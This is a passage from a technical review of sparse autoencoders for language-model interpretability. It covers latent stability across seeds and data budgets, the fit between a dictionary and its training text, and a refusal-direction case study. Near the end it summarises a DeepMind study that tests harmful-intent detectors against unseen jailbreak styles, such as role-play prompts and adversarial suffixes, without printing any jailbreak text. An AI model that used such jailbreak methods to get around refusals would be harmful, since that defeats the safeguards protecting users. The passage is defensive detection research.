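A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. That is far closer than chance, since two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional activations typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. But it still allows a large difference. If two latents have a cosine of 0.7, steering one unit along the first moves the activation 0.7 units along the second and about 0.7 units at right angles to it.

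The share of latents that match depends heavily on the threshold. For the Qwen BatchTopK SAE at 50 million tokens, 73% of latents match at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. Without any threshold, the two pairings already gave 67% of the Gemma BatchTopK latents the same partner at 5 million tokens, although the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. Such agreement is weak evidence that two latents have the same meaning. In one ReLU pair with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the small run fired on medical vocabulary and its partner fired on mathematical expressions and code.

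### Why some scores do not improve with data

Ghosh and colleagues also ran SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, and many of its scores did not rise steadily with the amount of training data. One reason is that a test can reward something the training loss does not. In the 12 ReLU configurations for Gemma, the absorption score was on average 9.8 percentage points worse at 500 million tokens than at 5 million, meaning more absorption. This fits Dorrell's result that absorption lowers the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty, since longer training would then increase absorption.

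Another reason is that a dictionary can pass most of these tests as long as some latent performs the task. Sparse probing, for example, tests single latents as classifiers, so two dictionaries can both score well with different latents.

Some of the variation in scores between training budgets is probably noise. For the Gemma BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and *k* = 80, sparse probing accuracy went from 73.2% to 78.7%, back to 72.9% and up to 76.5% as the budget grew. Each configuration has only one SAE per budget, so the effect of data cannot be separated from ordinary variation between training runs. The BatchTopK comparisons also cover only four configurations, so the lack of a significant difference on most tests is weak evidence that the budgets are equivalent.

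The choice of activations mattered as well as their number. As an alternative to random sampling, the team repeatedly picked the activation farthest from those already chosen, which favoured unusually long vectors. SAEs trained this way had latents that were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, but their reconstruction was worse. Part of the gain may come from sparsity, because these SAEs often had fewer active latents when tested, such as 51 per token instead of 80 in one case. SAEs with a lower *k* in the same set also had better description scores.

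### Training steps and the missing ceiling

The rise in shared latents may be partly due to longer training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they held the number of optimisation steps fixed, but this conflicts with their statement that they used each selected activation once, with a batch size of 2,048. At that batch size, a single pass takes about 2,441 steps for 5 million activations and about 244,000 for 500 million. To take 244,000 steps with 5 million activations, they would have had to use each one about 100 times or cut the batch size to about 20.

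The ReLU results suggest that the small runs took more than 2,441 steps. Training phased in the sparsity penalty over 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,441 would have ended with the penalty at about half strength and should have had a much higher L0. But in one Gemma configuration, L0 was 83.4 at 5 million tokens and 84.0 at 500 million. This evidence is only indirect, but anyone citing the experiment as a pure test of data quantity should mention the conflict.

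Each match rate compares a smaller run with a single 500-million-token run. The paper does not report how well two 500-million-token runs match each other, so there is also no ceiling against which to judge the rates. If two such runs shared 90% of their latents, a match rate of 28.9% at 50 million tokens would mean that the smaller dictionary was far from fully trained. If they shared only 35%, the smaller dictionary would match the full run almost as well as a second full run would.

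The runs may not have been independent either. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same number in both SAEs. If the runs had started from different random weights, the chance of any one pair sharing a number would be less than one in 16,000, so the runs probably started from the same weights. In that case, match rates between independent runs could be even lower.

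### When more data should lead to the same latents

The paper also includes a theorem on when an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data ends up with the same latents as one trained on all of it. It requires four assumptions:

1. Both runs have the same architecture, preprocessing and loss, and weight the data in the same way.
2. As the sample grows, the average loss on it approaches the average loss on all text of that kind, for every possible setting of the weights.
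3. Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
4. Every SAE with the lowest possible loss on all text has the same latents, apart from their order, and any SAE with clearly different latents has a clearly higher loss.

The proof first bounds the loss. Let *R* be the average loss on all text and *R̂* the average on the sample. Let *a* be the largest difference between the two for any weights, and *η* the amount by which training misses the lowest loss on the sample. For trained weights *θ̂* and ideal weights *θ*\*:

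$$R(\hat\theta)\le\hat R(\hat\theta)+a\le\hat R(\theta^*)+\eta+a\le R(\theta^*)+\eta+2a$$

The second assumption makes *a* shrink to zero, and the third does the same for *η*. Both SAEs therefore approach the lowest possible loss, and by the fourth assumption they approach the same latents.

The theorem gives no number of tokens at which this happens. It also depends on assumptions that real SAEs may not satisfy. Training runs can get stuck in different local optima, which would violate the third assumption, and several dictionaries may be equally good, which would violate the fourth. More data would not necessarily help in either case. Comparing runs with different random seeds shows how serious these problems are in practice.

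### Different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, introduced the matching criterion that Ghosh and colleagues later used. They set the threshold at 0.7 because cosines between paired latents fell into two groups, one high and one low. They trained nine SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of a feedforward sublayer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random initialisation. Two of these runs shared 42% of their latents, and about 35% of the latents in an average run had no match in any of the other eight. The 30% overlap mentioned earlier for Llama 3 8B came from dictionaries of 131,072 latents.

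Training on 8 billion tokens, 16 times the largest budget in the Ghosh study, did not make dictionaries agree, so more data alone is not enough. Longer training did raise their overlap, while more latents or a higher *k* lowered it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs.

Latents found in several runs were easier to describe on average, but a latent with a good description may not recur. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in another run fired on single characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run finds.

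Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public suite of dictionaries, started from the same random seed. Similarities between these dictionaries may therefore be partly due to the shared seed, and users cannot test with this suite whether a latent depends on the seed.

### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more favourable interpretation. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and on 1 billion tokens, and calculated how often each latent reappeared in the other 95 runs. They counted a latent as reappearing if its decoder cosine similarity with a latent in the other run was at least 0.7. They did not compare encoders, so their criterion is looser than Paulo and Belrose's. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75%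 of runs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

With more training, the unstable share of latents fell until it levelled off at about 8% with 10 billion tokens, while the stable share kept growing slowly. A lack of examples is unlikely to fully explain the instability. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, but 0.18% is still 1.8 million occurrences per billion tokens.

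Gerasimov and colleagues argue that different runs often divide the same part of the activation space along different axes. For example, suppose one dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The directions in each set are perpendicular, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. The highest cosine between latents from different sets is 2/3, so the match rate at a threshold of 0.7 is zero. A researcher could still steer along (1, 0, 0) with the second dictionary, but would have to combine all three latents, adding two thirds of each of the first two directions and subtracting one third of the last.

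To test whether this mechanism can produce instability, they generated artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other runs well.

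The evidence is less clear for GPT-2 than for the artificial example. The unstable latents effectively filled 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length, so we should expect considerable overlap by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

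They also found that removing unstable latents did little harm to reconstruction or next-word prediction, even when they removed four for every stable one they kept. This is reassuring about the average token but less so for a study of a rare behaviour, because removing a latent that matters only for a few prompts would barely affect an average over ordinary text.

A high match rate is not enough to choose one SAE over another, because a more stable SAE may explain less of the variance. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, fewer than 1% of latents were unstable, but these SAEs explained only 83% to 86% of the variance, compared with 86% to 90% for TopK SAEs. A high match rate does help to rule out a serious failure that automated descriptions can miss. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable latents, but automated descriptions could still score well.

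### Whether consistent dictionaries are achievable

In statistics, a model is identifiable if enough data determines its parameters. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) applies this idea to SAEs. It requires independent runs to learn a consistent dictionary and to produce nearly the same latent values for the same activation, apart from the order and sign of the latents. A consistent dictionary doesn't guarantee consistent values, because some dictionaries allow several equally accurate sparse descriptions of the same activation. The paper proves that the latents and their values are nearly identifiable if reconstruction is accurate, latents that fire together have nearly perpendicular directions, and the data contain sufficiently varied combinations of latents.

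Two ordinary TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with *k* = 40 had an average decoder cosine of 0.81 after matching, but their sets of active latents overlapped by only 40% (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). This is equivalent to the SAEs sharing about 23 of their 40 active latents on a token. A latent may therefore have a similar decoder direction in both SAEs but fire on different text, so a study that uses latents as detectors should also compare where they fire.

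Allowing latents to take negative values raised the overlap to 63%. The most elaborate version, which had a multi-step encoder, was almost perfectly consistent on one artificial dataset, but its overlap on Pythia was only 38%, lower than the ordinary SAE's. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining problem is optimisation, which corresponds to the third assumption in the theorem above.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call on researchers to measure consistency between runs as a standard criterion for judging SAEs. Otherwise, they argue, researchers may have to identify and label latents again after every run, and circuits built from those latents may not replicate. They propose measuring consistency by the average absolute cosine between decoder directions after one-to-one matching, and report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations.

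An average cosine similarity of 0.80 is not directly comparable with a match rate of 30% or 42%. If half of all latents matched perfectly and the other half had a cosine of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but the match rate at a threshold of 0.7 would be only 50%. Song and colleagues also present a theorem under which TopK SAEs must agree, given perfect reconstruction and a suitable set of examples. The number of examples in that set is *k* times the square of the number of ways to choose *k* latents from the dictionary. For 16,384 latents and *k* = 64, that is more than 10<sup>360</sup> examples. Agreement may need far fewer in practice, but the theorem cannot show that any real training budget is large enough.

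Changes to training may help more. Brzozowski and Chung (*Aligned Training*, 2026) require the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal one, and found greater consistency between runs on Gemma 2 2B. In ordinary SAEs, this inner product had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely a latent matched one in another SAE. The inner product is easy to calculate for a downloaded dictionary and can flag suspicious latents, but it doesn't replace a second run. Brzozowski and Chung also attribute the reported stability of archetypal SAEs to a shared starting point, so a consistency test needs to vary the whole initialisation.

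### A rare concept at different budgets

For a concept that occurs once per million tokens, the expected number of training examples is easy to work out:

| Training budget | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 5 |
| 50 million tokens | 50 |
| 500 million tokens | 500 |
| 4 billion tokens (Gemma Scope, 16K) | 4,000 |
| 16 billion tokens (Gemma Scope, 1M) | 16,000 |

If occurrences are independent, a training run of 5 million tokens has a 12% chance of including the concept at most twice. With one pass and a batch size of 2,048, only about 5 of the 2,441 training steps would include it, compared with about 500 steps in a run of 500 million tokens. Occurrences cluster in real text, because a rare topic often appears many times in one document and nowhere in the next thousand. All five occurrences might come from the same article, and a latent trained on them could learn the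 article's subject instead of the concept.

None of these experiments establishes how many occurrences of a concept are needed to learn a latent for it. Even 16,000 may not be enough if the dictionary is too narrow for such a rare concept. Good average reconstruction is almost no evidence that there were enough, since an error on one token in a million hardly changes the average.

### What to report

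A study whose conclusions concern individual latents should report four things about training:

1. **Tokens.** Give the number of distinct activations, the number of passes over them, the batch size and the number of steps, along with the expected number of occurrences of the concept.
2. **Seeds.** State how many runs with different random starts the study used, and whether they saw the same data in the same order. If there was only one, say so.
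3. **Match rate.** Give the percentage of shared latents between runs at full budget, along with the threshold, whether matching was one-to-one, and whether it used encoder directions, decoder directions or both.
4. **The latent in question.** Say in how many of the other runs it recurred, and whether it fired on the same tokens there.

The last item matters most because a dictionary's match rate doesn't determine whether the latent recurs in every run. A few extra runs can reveal an obvious failure but can't show that the latent is highly stable. If it recurs in all three further runs, its recurrence rate could still be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. If it recurs in none, the rate could be as high as 63%. Showing that it recurs at least 95% of the time would take 59 successes in 59 runs.

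If the latent doesn't recur, the researcher can test whether a group of latents in the other run spans its direction and has the same effect. If a search finds no suitable latent, it makes sense to repeat the whole search in another run, because the first may have missed one. A report of a positive finding might read: "We trained four SAEs on the same 500 million activations with different random starts. On average, two runs shared 41% of their latents (one-to-one matching, encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7). The latent we steered had a match in two of the other three runs, and steering with those matches had a similar effect."

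## Matching the training text to the behaviour under study

A dictionary's training text can run to billions of tokens and still contain very few examples of the behaviour under study. Most public dictionaries are trained on pretraining text, which rarely shows an assistant refusing a request. A researcher who uses one to study refusals may find no suitable latent, even though the chat model clearly treats the requests it refuses differently from those it answers.

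### The refusal case study

The most direct evidence comes from a 2024 interim report, which *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites as a case of SAEs missing refusal because of their training text. For the interim report, researchers trained two ReLU SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. One used the Pile, which is mostly web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots. The team wrapped each Pile document in the model's chat format, as if a user had typed it, so the training text for both included the special tokens that mark where a turn begins and ends.

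| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Web text | Chats | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |
| Chats | Web text | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |

On each kind of text, the SAE trained on the other kind explained 6 or 7 percentage points less variance than the SAE trained on that kind, and used more latents per token. These averages come from only 20 samples of 2,048 tokens each, but the pattern is expected.

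The difference was much larger for refusal. Arditi and others showed in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. The team found this direction by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless instructions from the average at the end of harmful ones, using 64 pairs. They then ranked each SAE's latents by how differently they fired on the two groups, took the top *k*, and found the weighted sum of their decoder directions closest to the refusal direction. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

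The two SAEs' latents also looked different. The top two in the chat SAE fired at the end of harmful requests. In the web-text SAE, the top one often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent mentions of harm in general, since it often fired on words such as "bomb" and not only at the end of the request. The chat SAE's latent closest to that direction also worked better for controlling refusal.

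The researchers suspect that frequency is the reason, because web text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains harmful instructions. Under Templeton and colleagues' rule, a dictionary of 32,768 latents has an even chance of containing a dedicated latent for a concept that occurs about 31 times per million tokens. Suppose that one request in 50 is harmful and that a request and its reply take 500 tokens. The end of a harmful request then occurs 40 times per million tokens of chat, which is just enough. If it were a thousand times rarer in web text, a dictionary would need about 25 million live latents for an even chance. These frequencies are invented, but they show how changing the training text can matter more than any practical increase in width.

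An SAE trained on only the users' side of the conversations, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one trained on 400 million tokens of the Pile, so the larger quantity of text did not make up for its poorer match to the behaviour under study.

The team then trained two more SAEs on the base version of the model, one on each dataset, and tested all four on the chat model's refusal direction. The SAE trained on the base model with chats did better than the one trained on the chat model with web text, so for this task the training text mattered more than whether the SAE was trained on the base or chat model.

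These results cover one small model, one behaviour and one type of SAE, with a single SAE for each dataset and model. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as one latent against 32, but the researchers didn't repeat the comparison with other random initialisations. They also didn't test whether a much wider SAE trained on web text would have found the missing latent.

### Why base-model dictionaries work on chat models

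If fine-tuning gave a model many new features, a dictionary trained on the base model should do badly on the chat version. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature Drift* on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on three layers of each base model, using 2 billion tokens of web text. Here too, changing the text had a larger effect than changing the model. Switching the test text from web pages to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3% (apparently percentage points).

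SAEs trained directly on chat models and chat text did about 9% better than the transferred ones, although they had a quarter as many training tokens.

The Qwen models were an exception, with hardly any loss from either change. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. If that is also true of Qwen 1.5, the refusal study used a family in which the base and chat versions are unusually similar. The study's finding that the text matters more than the model might then be weaker in other model families, at least for refusal.

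An earlier explanation for successful transfer was that fine-tuning barely changes the activations. To check this, Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat versions on the same text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up between 12.7% and 17.1% of tokens, depending on the layer. They then compared two ways of approximating the chat model's activation, the SAE's reconstruction and the base model's activation on the same token:

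$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\lVert x_{chat}-\hat{x}_{chat}\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{chat}-x_{base}\rVert^2}$$

The ratio of the average errors was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dictionary captured a good part of what fine-tuning had changed. Only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. The paper's term for this is feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones.

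The evidence for drift is suggestive but incomplete. Any two activations that far apart will tend to activate different latents, and the paper does not report how much the latents overlap for equally distant activations within one model. An SAE trained only on base activations also could not learn a feature that exists only in the chat model, so any such feature would mostly end up in the reconstruction error. Galichin and colleagues cite work that trained one SAE on both models at once and found features specific to fine-tuning, such as ones for tool use and apologies.

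Their refusal experiment shows that the average is a poor predictor for a single behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, they looked for the base-model latents that fired more on harmful than harmless instructions, first in the chat model and then in the base model. They combined these latents to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

| Latents combined | Cosine, chosen by firing in the chat model | Cosine, chosen by firing in the base model |
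|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

A cosine of 0.51 means that 64 latents together captured about 26% of the direction's squared length. This fits the earlier case study, where refusal was also scattered across web-text latents. Intervening with the 64 latents chosen from the chat model still had a clear effect on refusals, while intervening with those chosen from the base model had much less. Only 5 latents were in both groups.

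For someone who has only a base-model dictionary, this suggests selecting latents by how they fire in the chat model and testing them in groups. It also makes existing labels less reliable, since they describe when the latents fired before fine-tuning.

### Checking whether a dictionary fits the text

The simplest check is to measure explained variance on the text of interest. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. It explained 71.9% of the variance on text of that kind, 57.1% on chemistry, 45.5% on Russian and 34.8% on Japanese. The Llama Scope dictionary they tested lost much less on Russian, going from 67.2% to 65.7%, but fell to 55.1% on chemistry. Either result would have been hard to guess from a description of the training data.

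Explained variance doesn't show which latents have stopped behaving as expected. Dorrell offers a test for this based on the optimality condition described earlier, which rules out a "labrador" latent that fires only when "dog" does. For a possible parent and child latent, the test calculates

$$g = \frac{1-\cos\theta}{\max f_{child}/\mu_{child}}$$

where θ is the angle between their decoder directions, *μ*<sub>child</sub> is the child's average value over all the text, and the maximum covers only tokens on which the parent is silent. The pair violates the condition if *g* is above 1. For example, suppose the cosine is 0.1 and the child has an average value of 0.02 but reaches 3 on some token where the parent is silent. Then *g* = 0.9/150 = 0.006, and the pair passes easily. If the child never fires without the parent, the maximum is zero, *g* is infinite and the pair fails.

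The GPT-2 small dictionary that passed this test earlier has 24,576 latents and was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. Dorrell also tested it on other datasets, using about 65,000 tokens from each and checking all pairs of latents that fired on more than 0.5% of those tokens. He still found no violations on English Wikipedia or the Pile, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on code.

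In the French example, one latent fires on foreign words in English text, such as "résumé" or the words in "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia it fires so widely that a grammatical latent for "as" and "like" never fires without it. On OpenWebText, the grammatical latents paired with it in this way almost always fire without it, in one case 2,115 times out of 2,129.

A latent that fires on stray spaces in English prose fires on indentation in Python code. A second latent fires on islands and beaches in English text, but in Python it fires only inside nested indentation. Anyone who labelled the second latent from English text alone would wrongly conclude that the model represents beaches when it processes nested loops.

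The test is cheap because it needs only a small sample of text and no training. A violation is good evidence of a mismatch, but passing says little, as Dorrell's results for other layers show. He kept the text the same and applied the layer 8 dictionary to activations from other layers:

| Layer | Unexplained variance | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
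| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

Layers 7 and 9 had no violations, although their unexplained variance was about twice that of layer 8. At layer 10, the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation, yet only three pairs failed. The test is so lenient partly because a single token with the child active and the parent inactive can be enough to pass. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 violations came from one parent, which fires on all of the first 40 tokens of a passage at that layer but only on some of them at layer 8.

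A companion test checks whether the reconstruction error contains structure that an optimal SAE would have captured with its existing latents. The resulting ratio should be at most 1. French and German passed, with values in the same range as English (0.19 to 0.35), while code scored between 1.0 and 1.9. The two tests therefore detect different problems, so both are worth running alongside explained variance.

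Both tests might have missed the problem in the refusal study. Dorrell did not try chats, and a latent that fires only at the end of harmful requests would probably be too rare to enter the pairwise test. That test also can't examine a latent that the dictionary lacks. For TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, which the theory does not cover, a researcher could also run the test on ordinary text and look for pairs that fail only on the target text.

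### Dictionaries for a single domain

O'Neill and colleagues argue that researchers should stop trying to build one dictionary for everything. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same width. The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance at every L0, and included latents for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste. The Gemma Scope examples they give for medical text include latents for the word "often" and for "a" and "an", but these examples don't show how common such latents are.

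They also fitted a linear map to predict the SAE's error, the part of the activation missing from its reconstruction, from the original activation. If the map predicts well, the error contains linear structure that a better dictionary might have represented. Gemma Scope's error was more predictable in this way than theirs, which supports the idea that the general dictionary missed medical features and not just noise.

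The small amount of training text is a weakness. The medical SAEs were trained on 49 million tokens from a collection of roughly 50 million, so a test on the same collection would mostly reuse training text. After training on about that many tokens, the SAEs in the Ghosh study still shared fewer than half of their latents with a longer run. The widest medical SAE had over a million latents, which leaves about 47 training tokens per latent. The improvement in reconstruction may be real, but the individual latents are less certain.

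A domain dictionary is also less useful outside its domain, as the refusal study found when it tested the chat SAE on web text. This makes it harder to tell whether a latent for a medical concept is specific to medicine. A latent that fires on "prolapse" in medical text could also fire on "collapse" in economic news, but the SAE's training text contained no economic news.

Whether narrowing the training text reduces splitting is disputed. O'Neill and colleagues expect it to, because the latents can represent concepts that matter in the domain, but their main results measure reconstruction and interpretability, not splitting. Narrower text could plausibly increase splitting instead. It makes the domain's concepts more frequent, so at a fixed width more latents are available for each one, and the dictionary may split those concepts as a wider one does on general text. A direct comparison would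 count how many latents the domain-trained and general dictionaries each use for the same medical concept at equal L0.

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) raises a separate concern that training an SAE on text the model cannot handle well may produce latents that reflect the dataset rather than the model. It proposes training on text the model generated, as DeepMind partly did for the chat models in Gemma Scope 2. The concern applies, for example, to an SAE trained on instructions with a base model that never learned to follow them. The base-model SAE in the refusal study was close to this case and still did well, but chats would have been familiar to Qwen's base model if it had already seen many conversations.

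### A wider dictionary, fine-tuning or retraining

The easiest option is to use a wider public dictionary, because it requires no training, and this may be enough when a concept is only moderately rare. By the frequency rule, going from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents helps with concepts up to 64 times rarer. A wider dictionary does not help with a behaviour that is absent from the training text.

Extra latents may also subdivide features the SAE already represents instead of capturing new ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that occupy several dimensions, such as a circle of possible values. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divide the same circle into smaller and smaller arcs, and the paper suggests that this may leave fewer latents for rare features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)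 also warns that splitting and absorption get worse as dictionaries grow.

If the wider dictionary doesn't help, the researcher can adapt an existing one. Koriagin and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on their Qwen dictionary, with 1 billion tokens of training text for each domain. Their own method, SAE Boost, leaves the old SAE unchanged and trains a small second SAE to predict the old one's reconstruction errors on the new text. The final reconstruction is the sum of both outputs. The figures in the table are percentages of variance explained.

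| Method | General text | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.9 | 57.1 | 45.5 | 69.3 |
| Second SAE with 1,024 latents | 71.7–71.9 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 77.4 |
| 1,024 new latents in the old SAE | 70.8–71.6 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 77.0–77.4 |
| Fine-tuning the whole SAE | 44.8–51.7 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 85.0 |

Fine-tuning gave by far the best scores on the new domain and the worst on general text, where the number of active latents per token (L0) also rose from about 50 to between 66 and 95. Using a second SAE and adding latents to the old one worked about equally well. Adding latents gave slightly better reconstruction on chemistry and Russian but used more latents per token, 71 compared with 62 on Russian.

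Fine-tuning an SAE can improve its reconstruction without producing new latents. In an informal 2024 experiment on Gemma 2B with school and college textbooks, fine-tuning recovered slightly more of the model's performance than a second SAE did. But the fine-tuned latents fired on almost the same text as before, so their descriptions didn't change. The second SAE's latents fired less often on ordinary text and were less similar to the old ones. The textbook collections had only 1 to 10 million tokens, so a longer run like Koriagin's could well change the latents more.

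A second SAE therefore looks like the better first attempt for studying a specific concept. The old latents and their labels remain usable, and new latents are easy to identify. In the chemistry version, one new latent fired on hydrogen chemistry, while the old latent closest to it in direction was about personal relationships. But the method needs a lot of text. With fewer than 100 million tokens, adding the second SAE reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and this effect became negligible only after about 200 million.

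Retraining from scratch makes more sense when the whole setting differs from the old training text, as with chats. The refusal study suggests that a few hundred million tokens can be enough to find a useful latent in a small model, though a larger model may need more. The new latents will need new labels and a new comparison between runs.

Some behaviours are rare even in chats. A researcher can add prompts written to elicit them, but if these prompts are all worded similarly, the new latent may respond to the wording instead of the behaviour. It is therefore worth holding out some differently worded prompts for testing.

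## Testing whether features hold on new prompts

Held-out prompts reveal a problem only if they differ from the original ones in a way that matters. Even if the dictionary stays the same, a detector built from latents may fail to recognise its concept on new prompts, and a latent's label may no longer describe the text that activates it. Researchers call such prompts out-of-distribution, but the term can mean that they differ from the dictionary's training text, from the examples used to fit the detector, or from the examples on which the label was based. The detection studies below use the second sense.

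### Detecting harmful intent under new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful intent from the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, an instruction-tuned model. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model complied. The team compared SAE latents with a linear probe, a linear classifier fitted to the activations using labelled examples. A probe that can use the whole activation might pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team expected a detector limited to a few meaningful latents to do better on new prompts because it would avoid this problem.

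The test prompts differed from the training prompts in three ways:

| | For fitting the detectors | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks added to harmful prompts | Three role-play prompts and a machine-generated suffix | Two other jailbreak prompts |
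| Instructions that make a harmful text harmless | Count the words in it; ignore it | Repeat it in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |
| Number of examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

A jailbreak is text meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The harmless instructions create prompts that resemble harmful requests but are harmless. For example, when "How many words are in the following text?" comes before a harmful request, the prompt includes the full wording of that request, but the model only has to count the words.

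The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single latent could not fit the training prompts. A combination of about 20 latents fit them and did nearly perfectly on the validation prompts, but it did clearly worse on the new prompts.

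The original Gemma Scope SAE was trained on text that included no replies from the model. Fine-tuning it on real chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the harmful and harmless prompts themselves to the fine-tuning text made no significant further difference, though the team describes the measurements as noisy.

Smith and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This lowered the score by 0.0018 on held-out prompts of the familiar kind and by 0.048 on the new prompts, so testing only on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of the loss. If these are differences in AUROC, as they appear to be, the probe's chance of ranking a harmful new prompt below a harmless one rose from about 0.1% to 5%.

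The latents helped find faults in the data. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated the two training sets seemed to fire on question marks, because only Alpaca contained questions. Smith and colleagues then removed such formatting differences, which probably helped the linear probe too. The final comparison therefore doesn't measure this benefit of SAEs, although the team thinks simpler methods could have found the same faults.

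### Whether this is a result about SAEs

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the right concepts imprecisely or missed some of them. Its latents may represent accidental differences between the datasets just as well as the real signal, in which case using only a few latents would not prevent reliance on those differences.

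In the comments on the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment tests interpretability in general more than SAEs, because it tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He argued that this could be false even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable concepts, so detectors using a few of its latents might still generalise no better than a linear probe. He thinks a fairer test would let a person use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the detector may use.

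Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, replied that if SAEs are justified by their practical use, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a slightly lower score, but he took the large gap as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAE was poor. He also said that this experiment was only one of several reasons the team had given SAE research a lower priority.

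Marks's objection applies to the detectors built from a few latents, but less to the probe on the reconstruction. That probe could use everything the SAE preserved, so its drop in performance on new prompts suggests that the SAE lost relevant information. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because several directions can fit the training prompts equally well, and the probe may have learned one that generalises poorly.

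Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept may differ slightly from the benchmark's, so a latent that tracked the model's concept perfectly would still disagree with some of the benchmark's labels. The commenter proposed testing whether latents predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses. A researcher who wants to filter harmful requests needs a latent that matches human labels, but a poor match is weak evidence that the latent fails to describe the model.

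### Results on 113 other tasks

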